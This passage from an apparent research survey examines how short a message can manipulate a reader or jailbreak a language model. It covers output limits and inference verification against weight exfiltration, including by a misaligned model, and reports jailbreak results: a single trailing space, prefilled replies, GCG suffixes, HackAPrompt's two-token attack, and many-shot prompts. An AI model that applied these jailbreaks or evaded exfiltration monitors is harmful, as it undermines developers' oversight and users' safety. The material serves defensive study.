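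Observing a few bits, such as a password, can greatly increase how much information a sender can transmit. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million bits. A sender who knows the password can transmit all million bits, while one who has to guess it can transmit only about a billionth of a bit on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which measures a different quantity and already accounts for lucky guesses in its blind term.

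Counting the sentences an AI could send gives a bound on its chance of doing harm. Suppose the most effective single sentence, sent to everyone, would work on a fraction p of readers. An AI that learns k bits about its reader can prepare at most 2^k different sentences, one for each thing it might have learned. Each works on at most a fraction p of readers, so the AI's chance of success is at most 2^k × p. Capping the output at k bits gives the same bound, because it also limits the AI to 2^k sentences. Operators who impose both limits can rely on the smaller one.

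If p is one in a million, 10 bits of information about the reader raise the maximum risk to about one in a thousand, and 20 bits remove the guarantee. Identifying one person among 8 billion takes 33 bits. An AI that already holds information about many individuals may therefore need only the reader's name, so the reader's anonymity would have to be very good for this bound to help.

### Whether such a sentence exists

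The most direct reply is to accept that free text is dangerous and stop the AI from producing it. *AI box question* grants that a superintelligence could do anything to a person through a text terminal, then asks what harm it could do if it could only pick from a short list such as "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". This is the same restriction as Armstrong and O'Rourke's list of permitted answers, and it leaves the AI very few ways to influence the reader, however well it knows them.

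Nobody who answered the question described how a "Yes" could do harm. Like Arbital, the respondents doubted that anyone could save the world with such restricted access. They added that developers have to see much more than a few answers to debug a system, and that others could steal the technology and run it without the fixed menu. One respondent thought the debate was out of date because people were rushing to give AI systems full access to the web. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will use a fixed menu, but they don't show that one sentence is enough.

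A different reply is that the argument assumes, without showing it, that some sentence would work on the person in question. Intelligence helps a sender find such a sentence but can't create one if none exists. There must be some minimum length, since no single character could convince anyone of much. People also differ, and there's no obvious reason why each of them should have a weakness that one sentence could exploit. One sceptic added that if Yudkowsky had a general method of controlling people through text, his institute would have no trouble finding donors.

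A gatekeeper can also make persuasion irrelevant by running a script that answers any message with "AI DESTROYED", but then nobody learns anything from the AI. A commenter observed that such precautions get closer and closer to not having the AI at all.

### What would count as evidence

One well-documented success would show that a sentence can be enough for some person, while failures can only lower the estimate of how often it happens. If 300 gatekeepers each read one sentence and none released the AI, the success rate for that kind of sender and gatekeeper would be below 1% with 95% confidence, but a more capable sender might still succeed.

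A useful test would end after the first message, give gatekeepers a real reason to refuse, and publish the transcripts. Hal Finney, an early reader of Yudkowsky's rules, suggested that others question the gatekeeper in public before the game to show how committed the gatekeeper was. This would make a release much more convincing.

The *AI box* thread also contains a good design for testing the claim about knowledge. In one condition, the AI player knows who the gatekeeper is and can research them without limit. In the other, a third party arranges the game and neither player knows anything about the other. If short messages are powerful because the sender has a good model of the reader, the informed players should win far more often, and their advantage should grow as senders become more capable. If even very capable AI senders with a full profile did no better than senders who knew nothing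 about the reader, that would count heavily against the one-sentence view. Persuasion experiments with language models have tested part of this, though on opinions instead of decisions to release an AI.

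## The view that output limits protect large secrets, not people

Most people who build output limits want to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a secured system, rather than to protect readers. They worry most about a model's weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

A model's weights are a very large file, and a thief needs nearly all of it. One terabyte (TB, a trillion bytes) contains 8 trillion bits, as much information as 70 billion English sentences of 20 words. Christiano would start to distrust a channel somewhere between 27 and 100 bits. A limit that protects weights can be billions of times looser than that, so a company with millions of customers can use one, but it would not stop a manipulative message that fits in a sentence.

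### Greenblatt's upload limit

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed capping the total amount of data that can leave the servers running a developer's best model. Most security measures try to keep intruders out, but this cap is meant to work even if intruders already control the servers. If the only connection to the outside can carry 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, intruders can't send out more than that, whatever software they run. The defenders then have to protect one simple limit instead of a large and constantly changing system.

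The limit can't be lower than the amount of text the company sends its customers, so the proposal depends on how that amount compares with the size of the weights. Greenblatt gave an economic reason to expect the two to be similar. A developer who expects a model to write far more tokens than it read in training would usually do better to spend more on training and sell a better model. He therefore guessed that the lifetime output of a company's best model would be at most 10 to 100 times its training data, and might be smaller than the training data. Developers who follow a well-known rule for dividing up a training budget train on about 20 tokens per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), so a model whose output equals its training data writes about 20 tokens per parameter. At the top of Greenblatt's range it writes about 2,000, and its output is no longer close in size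 to the weights.

Greenblatt also considered an extreme case in which a model 100 times the size of GPT-4, with 100 TB of weights, writes a short book for every person on Earth. At 100,000 tokens each, 8 billion books come to 8 × 10^14 tokens. At two bytes per token, they would take up 1,600 TB, 16 times the size of the weights. But he hoped to compress text to 0.1 bits per token, which would shrink the books to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

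He gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without a strong guarantee. He later became somewhat less optimistic because developers had started selling smaller models that do more reasoning before they answer. Smaller models are easier to steal, though the extra reasoning adds little to the defender's problem because most of it never has to leave the servers.

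### When a day's text is as large as the weights

The time a thief needs to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the amount of data the thief can send out each day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of outgoing text a day. With a limit just above normal traffic, the theft would take about one day. If the thief could send only a hundredth as much, 10 GB a day, it would take about 100 days.

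Both inputs are rough. Roy Rinberg later explained that he based his figure of 1 TB of text a day for OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He counted two bytes per token, assumed that half of the tokens were output, and guessed that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter. These numbers multiply to 4 TB, not 1 TB, which would cut the estimate from a day to six hours. But half is probably too high, and if only a tenth of the tokens are output, the total is 0.8 TB, close to his original figure.

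A commenter made another estimate using Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of these were output, Google sent out about 7 TB of text a day, or 0.7 TB from each of ten data centres. If output kept growing at the rate of the previous two months for another eight months, it would be 16 times larger. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 to 3 TB depending on how precisely the company stores each one. The commenter concluded that a data centre's daily output and a frontier model's weights are both between 1 and 10 TB, and Rinberg largely agreed.

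| Weights | Outgoing text per day | Cut in usable capacity | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 TB | none | 1 day |
| 1 TB | 4 TB | none | 6 hours |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | none | 2.4 hours |
| 10 TB | 1 TB | none | 10 days |
| 1 TB | 1 TB | 100-fold | 100 days |
| 1 TB | 10 TB | 100-fold | 10 days |

These times assume that the thief takes over the whole connection. One commenter suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. The limit matters because it gives people time to notice. According to Rinberg and colleagues, nobody can react if the weights leave within minutes, but if the theft takes days or weeks, a security team can find it and stop it. If it takes years, the stolen model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it.

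The secret also has to be large for an output limit to protect it. Many organisations run a public model with a small private add-on, which may take up only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg estimated that a team of about 20 AI safety researchers sends out 700 megabytes a day through its use of AI tools. With a limit at that level, stealing an add-on would take between 20 minutes and 7 hours. Stealing a password or an encryption key would take even less time.

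### Compressing the text so that the limit can be lower

Text is easier to compress than model weights, so the defender can lower the output limit without cutting customers off. The servers compress each reply before it leaves, and a machine outside decompresses it.

The best compression methods use a second, smaller language model. The sending and receiving machines run identical copies of it, and it predicts each token of the reply in turn. A token to which it gave probability p takes about −log2 p bits to send, so a token given a probability of 90% takes 0.15 bits and one given a probability of 0.1% takes about 10. The smaller model can be public, so the developer loses nothing if a thief copies it. In an early experiment for Greenblatt's proposal, Fabien Roger compressed the output of a family of small models to less than 1 bit per token. He and Greenblatt thought that reaching 0.1 bits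 would need further measures, such as training the large model to write text that the small one can predict more easily.

Rinberg and different co-authors studied this in 2026. Earlier work had used language models to compress Wikipedia text to about 10% of its size, compared with about 33% for gzip, a common compression program. Ten per cent is 0.8 bits per character, which is within Shannon's bounds for English, so such text probably can't be compressed much further if the machine outside has to restore it exactly. On real chatbot conversations, a general model reached 18%. Adding small modules trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, lowered this to 9%, or to 10% if the system had to choose the module from the user's question alone. In the 1 TB example, compression to 10% increases the time from one day to ten. The gain is smaller if these percentages refer to raw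 text, which takes four or five bytes per token, because the estimate of 1 TB a day already assumes two bytes per token.

Customers can usually accept any wording of an answer as long as it is useful. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to mathematics and coding problems as briefly as possible, then compressing the result, shrank the text to about 3% of its original size. Generating several answers and sending the most compressible one saved only about 30%.

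The most extreme method works like the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the secure servers (Claude Haiku, in the experiments) drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether its approach to an integral is correct. The large model (Claude Opus) answers them, and the small model uses the replies to revise its draft. The servers can run their own copy of the small model to generate the same questions, so only the ten replies, totalling 10 bits, have to cross the limited connection. A typical Opus answer to a competition mathematics problem takes about 18,000 bits.

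This corrected 23% to 72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong on its own on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Some of the improvement didn't come from the large model. In 31% of the successful cases the large model said "yes" to every question, and on the easier tests the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The method also fails when the small model lacks a fact it can't guess, or doesn't ask about its actual mistake.

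Rinberg doesn't consider the method ready for use. A company could use ordinary compression whenever the method fails, but those replies would make up most of the data sent. If half of all replies were still compressed to only 3% of their size, the average would be about 1.5%, even if the other half shrank to almost nothing. The example would then take about two months, rather than the years it would seem to take with 10-bit answers.

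### Checking that the text is what the model would have written

Compression lets the defender lower the limit, but the thief can still try to use all the remaining capacity. A second group of defences checks the outgoing text for signs of hidden data.

Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggests passing everything that leaves the servers through a small language model and blocking any output with too high a perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text, and equals 2 raised to the number of bits per token. The Reddit stories that Zhong and colleagues measured have a perplexity of about 13, whereas tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 have one of at least 32,000. The filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. If it let 1 GB of unchecked data through every day, a thief would need 2,000 days to copy 2 TB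 of weights, and at 100 MB a day, 20,000 days. However, fluent text can hide data too, and Rinberg and colleagues regard the filter only as a cheap first defence.

Their own method, inference verification, relies on how language models choose words. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one at random using a starting number called a seed. A second run with the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same reply, but tiny rounding differences between computers occasionally change which token is picked. In the team's experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. Everywhere else, only one token is correct, and any other token shows that something has interfered.

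In the proposed system, a trusted log records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate server, isolated from those that serve customers, picks logged replies at random and runs them through a clean copy of the model. Checking a reply takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process a finished reply in a single pass instead of one token at a time. The security team then investigates replies that differ too much from what the clean copy would have produced.

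Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game to prove how much this can achieve. The attacker's program on the server receives n random bits, which stand for part of the weights, and hides them in a reply. A checker, called the warden, either flags the reply or lets it through. An accomplice outside then tries to reconstruct the bits. The attacker wins if the warden doesn't flag the reply and the accomplice gets every bit right. A checking rule is secure at level (α, ε) if it flags an honest reply with probability at most α and no attacker beats blind guessing by more than ε.

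Suppose the warden tolerates at most τ bits of surprise per token. Then at most 2^(ℓτ) different replies of ℓ tokens can pass, and the attacker's advantage over guessing is

ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n.

An unflagged reply therefore can't reliably carry more than ℓτ bits. In effect, the warden restricts the attacker to a list of permitted answers, like Armstrong and O'Rourke's.

The researchers measured how many bits could get past the warden on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 ordinary chat prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For each token, they estimated the probability that an honest run with the same seed would have produced it. They also checked whether a suspicious token was at least among the model's top few candidates. A token restricted to the top eight can carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 16 if any token is allowed.

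On the largest model, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, or about 0.08 bits per token if the capacity is taken as 16 bits per token. The theft in the 1 TB example would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The limit could be tighter if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the attacker has little time to search for convenient replies. On a simplified model with two possible tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the bound is about 0.02 bits per token, and the theft would take more than two years.

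These figures are upper bounds on how much any method could hide, so they don't depend on guessing what an attacker would try. But they come from ordinary prompts, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much more an attacker could hide by choosing the prompts. They also didn't test models as large as the ones companies most want to protect.

False alarms could be a practical problem. The abstract gives a rate below 10^−2, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10^−2 per cent, or 0.01%. A terabyte of text a day is about 500 billion tokens at two bytes each, so checking all of it would raise 50 million false alarms a day at the lower rate and 5 billion at the higher one. A security team would have to add up the flags by user or by machine and look for unusual totals. It could check a random sample instead of everything. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99%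 chance of including at least one.

The guarantee also assumes that the checking server is honest, that the log is complete and protected from tampering, and that the attacker can't predict which replies will be checked. The attacker must not control the seeds or have another way to send data, such as the timing of replies, a concern also raised in the proposal of a safe number of bits for human readers. The scheme doesn't address physical theft, or copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which a later section covers.

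Compression adds to the 200-fold slowdown only if it also makes replies shorter. If a token can carry at most 0.08 hidden bits, it can still carry that much after the file containing it is compressed. The main reason to have both verification and a hard limit is that verification slows down a thief who wants to stay hidden, while a hard limit also delays one who doesn't care about getting caught and just wants to finish before anyone responds.

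### What Anthropic has adopted

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security measures are meant to make it very hard for most attackers to steal model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "egress bandwidth controls", or limits on outgoing data, first among the main additions. The company describes these controls as preliminary and more unusual and experimental than its other new measures, many of which follow established practice elsewhere.

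When Anthropic announced the controls, it said it expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. This is close to Greenblatt's goal, but Anthropic had not yet reached it. Setting a limit had already helped by forcing the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic added that it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limits are a step in that direction.

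The controls were still in place nine months later. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and easier to detect. Neither document gives the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how many hours or days it would add to a theft.

Both documents exclude the most capable attackers. ASL-3 covers criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders with little access, but not governments that specifically target the company or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Yet an upload limit is most valuable against these attackers, since they are the most likely to get past everything else. RAND, a research organisation, makes a similar distinction in its proposed five-level scale for weight security. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise it, a system at level 3 can probably stop criminal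 syndicates or insiders, one at level 4 can stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations. Rinberg's team, which includes an Anthropic employee, designed inference verification to help move from level 3 to level 4.

The thief could also be the model. Greenblatt wanted upload limits to guard against misaligned models as well as human attackers, and a cap on the connection works the same way for both. Guarding against misaligned models may matter more now than it did in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

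### What these limits leave alone

Of these methods, the game of twenty questions comes closest to protecting a reader, because the small model writes the text the reader sees and the large one controls only ten bits of it. One researcher has suggested using this method to get work out of a powerful but untrusted model. A weaker, trusted model would take all the actions and could consult the stronger one only through yes-or-no questions. Rinberg thought this would very likely make it extremely hard for the stronger model to insert, say, a hidden flaw into a program.

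A refinement would let the stronger model answer freely but count each answer against a budget, according to how hard it is for the weaker model to predict, much as Christiano measured queries. Either way, this differs from the limits that protect weights, because it restricts each exchange to a few bits, whereas an upload limit restricts the total for all users, however the company divides it.

Even the strict limit in the example, 10 GB a day, lets a 20-word sentence through in about a tenth of a millisecond. A perplexity filter would pass the sentence because it is ordinary English. Inference verification would also pass it if the model really wrote it, since the clean copy would write the same thing. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defence against a model whose intended behaviour is to give away its weights, and the same holds for a model that manipulates its readers.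 Rinberg also says the compression methods do nothing to stop a user from making a dangerous query.

Anthropic uses separate classifiers to check the content of replies. When Claude Opus 4 launched, these screened only for information about biological weapons, so a manipulative sentence on any other subject could have passed them too.

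## How short a working jailbreak can be

The shortest known jailbreak is a single space. Researchers can send a language model millions of messages and count how many work, but nobody can measure how short a message could manipulate a careful person.

### One extra space

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding a single space made several open models answer requests they would normally refuse. Chat software puts a user's message into a template, which adds standing instructions, labels that show who is speaking and, at the end, a cue for the model to start its reply. The space was added after this cue. The researchers discovered the effect through an error in another experiment.

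The team sent each model 100 harmful requests, with and without the extra space, and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmful replies without the space | Harmful replies with the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
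| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Larger models were not reliably safer. On versions with 13 billion parameters, the rate rose from 1% to 72% for Vicuna and from 12% to 93% for Guanaco. It stayed at zero for Llama 2. Searching for refusal phrases tends to overestimate success, but the lead authors read ten replies from each 7B-class model and agreed with the automatic verdict in 74 of 80 cases. Errors at that rate can't explain the result on Vicuna-7B, though they could explain the small rise on MPT.

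Lin and colleagues propose an explanation based on how models split text into tokens. Nearly every English word follows a space, so a model's vocabulary usually stores the space and the start of the word as one token, and a space on its own is rare. In 10,000 samples of web text, a lone space most often came before a number. After a lone space, a model therefore tends to write a number, and a reply that starts with "1." usually becomes a list of steps. Many models started replies with a number when the extra space was present, and none did without it.

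Llama 2 starts every reply with a space anyway, which suggested that some step in its training had produced a pattern that happens to protect it. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 examples, but put a space before each example for one copy. The attack then worked on 23% of requests to that copy and 99% of requests to the other. Punctuation marks could still jailbreak the copy trained with spaces.

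Finding this jailbreak takes only about 5 bits of selection, because there are fewer than 40 common punctuation marks and whitespace characters to try. On Falcon nearly all of them worked, although those other than the space were more likely to produce gibberish. Christiano's guess that 10^8 random queries would contain no attack on a careful person clearly doesn't apply to these models.

The space is in the template, not the user's message, so a cap on the length of users' messages wouldn't stop this attack. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can't change the template, but an attacker could do so by, for example, tampering with a software library that many developers use. An engineer could also add the space by mistake. Lin and colleagues present the space as a way to study models, not as a practical attack.

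### Why the first few tokens of a reply matter

A single token can have such a large effect because safety training often does little more than change the probabilities of the first few output tokens, so that the model opens with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that making a model without safety training more likely to start with a refusal phrase was enough to make it about as safe as a trained one. Conversely, if anything makes a safety-trained model start its reply differently, the protection quickly fails.

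The most direct way to exploit this is to write the start of the model's reply. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, whose interface allowed it. They started each reply with a short phrase that agreed to the request and restated it. With GPT-4 as the judge, one try per request and no other tricks, this worked on 64% of 50 harmful requests to Claude 3 Opus and 36% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten tries, the rates were 96% and 66%. When they added a long hand-written prompt and allowed up to 100 tries, GPT-4 counted the attack as successful on every request to every Claude model they tested, although it was wrong about some of Claude 2.1's replies.

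Users who can't write the start of a reply have to influence it from inside their own message. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how GCG suffixes do this. They generated 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked the flow of information from the suffix to different parts of the text after it. The jailbreaks almost always failed when they blocked the flow to the last few template tokens, just before the reply, but only occasionally when they blocked other routes. Copying the model's internal activity at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

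The suffix also does more than produce an agreeable first word. Even when the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model, blocking the same route stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes. The single space comes right after these template tokens, as close to the reply as any input can be. That may be why one token there can have an effect that usually takes a user twenty tokens to achieve.

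Suffixes made by the same method varied widely in how many instructions they worked on. Most succeeded on more than 2%, and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%.

### Whether longer attacks work better

Studies disagree about how a suffix's length affects its success. In principle, an attacker allowed a longer suffix should never do worse, since they could keep a working 20-token suffix and add tokens that make no difference, if such tokens exist.

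Andriushchenko and colleagues built their suffixes by random search, which changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps changes that make "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. They attached the suffix to a hand-written prompt of more than 200 words, so the whole message was much longer than the suffix. In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) produced suffixes that read like ordinary text. Their program optimises a series of vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, then has the model put the vectors into words. It repeats this up to 15 times. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) compared GCG suffixes of two lengths and tried to remove tokens from them.

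| Source | Attack and target | Success by suffix length |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues | Random search on Gemma-7B, 1,000 iterations | Best at about 25 tokens, worst at 60 |
| Li and colleagues | Fluent suffixes on Llama-2-7B | 13% at 50 tokens, 19.5% at 100, 42% at 200, 65% at 300 |
| Mu and colleagues | GCG, average of three open models | 77% at 20 tokens, 81% at 30 |

The percentages come from searches for certain phrases and are probably too high. When Li's team used a stricter model judge for the 200-token suffixes, the measured success rate fell from 42% to 28%.

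The results conflict mainly because longer suffixes can work better but are harder to find. In 1,000 iterations, random search can start a change at each position about 40 times in a 25-token suffix, but only about 17 times in a 60-token one. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that longer suffixes made "Sure" less likely on average. Better 60-token suffixes probably exist, but the search stopped before it found them. Very long suffixes also often led the model to agree and then answer an unrelated request, which more searching for "Sure" wouldn't fix.

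An automated search can miss the best known suffix even when that suffix is only one token long. Lin and colleagues ran GCG with a one-token suffix on Vicuna-7B for 100 steps. It kept switching between tokens without settling, so they tested the five it had chosen most often. The best of these worked on 81% of requests and the worst on 12%. None worked as often as a single space, which the search could also have picked. Since GCG can miss the best known token among about 32,000, its failure to find a good two-token suffix wouldn't show that none exists.

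Capacity probably explains part of the rise in success with length that Li and colleagues measured, since fluent text holds fewer bits per token than arbitrary text. Their reported perplexities, calculated with the older model GPT-2, correspond to about 300 bits at 50 tokens, 540 at 100, 1,200 at 200 and 1,330 at 300, so a fluent suffix of 50 tokens holds about as much information as 20 arbitrary tokens. But between 200 and 300 tokens the information grew by only about a tenth, while success rose from 42% to 65%. Extra text alone doesn't explain that increase either, because fluent suffixes the team made from random vectors worked on only 2% of requests to the same model.

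On average, Mu and colleagues could delete only 4.1% of a 20-token suffix, which is less than one token, and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, or about two. In one case they cut 30 tokens to 18. This shows that most tokens in a finished suffix contribute something, since the search chose them to work together. It doesn't establish the minimum length, because a different, shorter suffix might also work, just as a sentence from which nobody can delete a word may still have a shorter paraphrase. The comparison between 20 and 30 tokens is also slightly unfair, because both searches ran for 250 steps but the longer one took 20% more computing time.

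An attack's success also depends on where its tokens sit in the message. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to optimise tokens for the start of a message instead of the end. This raised the success rate from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but lowered it from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B. Trying the same tokens in both positions helped most when an attack was transferred to a different model. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked on 24% of requests to Vicuna when placed at the end, and on 73% when success in either position counted. Part of that gain comes from having two tries, but a study that tests only suffixes will miss some short attacks.

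The number of positions limits an attacker much less if the attacker doesn't have to use real tokens. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models by inserting vectors they chose directly into the model. With no limits on the vectors, a small number were enough for the attack to succeed nearly every time. In Llama-2-7B, for example, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, one position can hold over 65,000 bits, compared with 15 for a real token. Users can't send vectors through an ordinary chat interface, so the test measures how sensitive a model is to one position, not what an outsider could do.

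### Short prompts written by people

Automated searches usually fix an attack's length in advance, but competitions can reward people for finding short attacks. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest early competition, which rewarded short attacks and drew over 600,000 prompts from more than 2,800 people. Each of its ten challenges gave a model a task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Competitors had to insert text into the instructions that made the model output either a fixed phrase or a secret key.

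Successful prompts are often very long, and others had suggested limiting input length as a defence, so the organisers penalised every token to find out whether short prompts would still work. A prompt's score was the difficulty of the challenge times a large constant, minus the number of tokens, and attacks on ChatGPT scored double. The constant is 100,000 in their formula and 10,000 in their worked example. Even with the smaller number, cutting a prompt from 200 tokens to 100 would raise its score by only about 1%. But competitors solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, and after that, shortening their prompts was one of the few ways they could still raise their scores. Some teams partly automated the shortening.

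Prompts in the competition first got longer, then got shorter as the deadline approached. Schulhoff and colleagues think the early increase came from an attack that adds thousands of characters so that the model has little room left to write. This helps when the model would otherwise keep writing after the target phrase. One notable success was what the organisers call the "Two Token Attack", on a challenge where the model had a secret key and instructions not to reveal it.

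Two tokens can carry at most about 30 bits, near the bottom of the range in which Christiano expected attacks on a careful person to begin. But this comparison makes the attack look more powerful than it was, because the key was already in the model's instructions and the attack only had to make the model repeat it. None of the challenges required extracting dangerous information, and a model that reveals a key for a game may still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

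The only challenge that nobody solved restricted the alphabet to emoji instead of limiting length. There are thousands of emoji, and each can carry about as many bits as an ordinary token, so capacity wasn't the problem. Schulhoff and colleagues suspected that competitors gave up because they couldn't tell whether they were getting closer, and that the challenge might have no solution. A restriction that makes search harder may therefore work better than one that reduces capacity by the same amount.

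*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a later competition that rewarded short attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email. It covered ten models and five defences. Competitors wrote text for the agent to come across while it worked, and an attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The person with the shortest successful prompt on each challenge won $200, and others could take the prize by finding a shorter one.

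### Attacks that need length

Some jailbreaks work only because they are long. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with examples in which an assistant does what the attacker wants, and the model continues the pattern. The attack exploits models' ability to learn a task from examples, so it tends to get stronger as the attacker adds more of them.

Zaremba and colleagues measured how the length of a working attack depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. They gave o1-mini and o1-preview, two early reasoning models, arithmetic and mathematics problems together with a passage they told the models to ignore. The passage contained many examples with wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem, or the correct answer plus one. More examples made the attack more successful, but at any given length, success fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. A passage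 long enough to work when a model answers quickly may therefore be too short when the same model reasons for longer.

One exception was an attack whose examples multiplied each correct answer by seven. It failed on models that did very little reasoning, probably because they couldn't work out the pattern. It worked when the models reasoned a bit more, then failed again when they reasoned much more. A prompt that made the models reason less also made a many-shot attack of 64 examples more effective, especially on o1-mini.

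The results were less clear for harmful requests, where it isn't always obvious what a model should refuse. The many-shot attack succeeded less than 5% of the time with the original wording and up to 25% of the time when the researchers rewrote the requests in the past tense. Having the model reason longer didn't seem to help with the past-tense versions. Zaremba and colleagues think this is because many of those requests have acceptable answers, which would make some of the "successes" harmless.

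### A theory of how much text is enough

Many-shot attacks treat each example as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The number α is the weight of the bad writer before the model reads anything, and good safety training makes it tiny. A prompt changes the weights. If a sentence is more likely to come from the bad writer than the good one, the model's next sentence is more likely to come from the bad writer too. Let β be the average amount of such evidence in a sentence by the bad writer, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A prompt of

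(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is then enough to bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the bad writer's.

Safety training adds little to the length a jailbreak needs, because that length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In experiments on LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that log 1/α was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of one to seven sentences. Making the bad behaviour another million times rarer would add 14 to the logarithm, which is less than one extra sentence if β is 20 and about three if β is 5. Training may even help the attacker, because it can also make the two writers easier to tell apart. The estimated β was five times larger for a model with safety training than for one without.

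To test the theory, the researchers trained a copy of Llama-2-13B to show the bad behaviour, had it write sentences, and used these as a prompt for the ordinary version. The ordinary version began to show the bad behaviour after about three sentences, or about four if it had a standing instruction to behave well. The theory also predicts that a defence that generates n replies and shows only the best one adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs. For 100 replies, this is about a quarter of a sentence if β is 20 and about one sentence if β is 5. Jailbreaking the model through a conversation takes more text than using a single prompt, because each refusal is evidence that the good writer is producing the text.

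The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient but not necessarily the minimum. It covers prompts sampled from the bad writer, and a prompt found by search could have the same effect in fewer words. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might in theory protect a model, but a limit below the theorem's number doesn't guarantee safety.

The same mixture does imply a minimum, but in bits rather than sentences. To make the bad writer as likely as the good one, a prompt must be about 1/α times more probable under the bad writer than under the good one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the prompt's probability under the good writer can be at most about α, so it must contain at least log₂ 1/α bits of surprise under the good writer, or 26 to 43 bits on the estimates above. In ordinary English, at one bit per character, this is about five to eight words. This is the same kind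 of limit as Christiano's, which also measures a message by its improbability.

A limit on tokens wouldn't enforce this minimum, because a single token can be very surprising if it almost never appears in a given place. A lone space at the end of a chat template may be one example.

These results depend on how well the mixture describes a real model. The theorem assumes that the bad writer stays bad whatever it reads, and that each further sentence adds evidence at a rate of at least β. The minimum in bits assumes that the good writer stays good, so a prompt can do harm only by shifting the mixture's weights. Nobody knows how to separate an actual model into two such writers, and Wolf's team used specially trained copies instead. They also tested behaviours such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Three sentences may be enough to elicit these but not dangerous chemistry.

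### Training on short attacks to stop long ones

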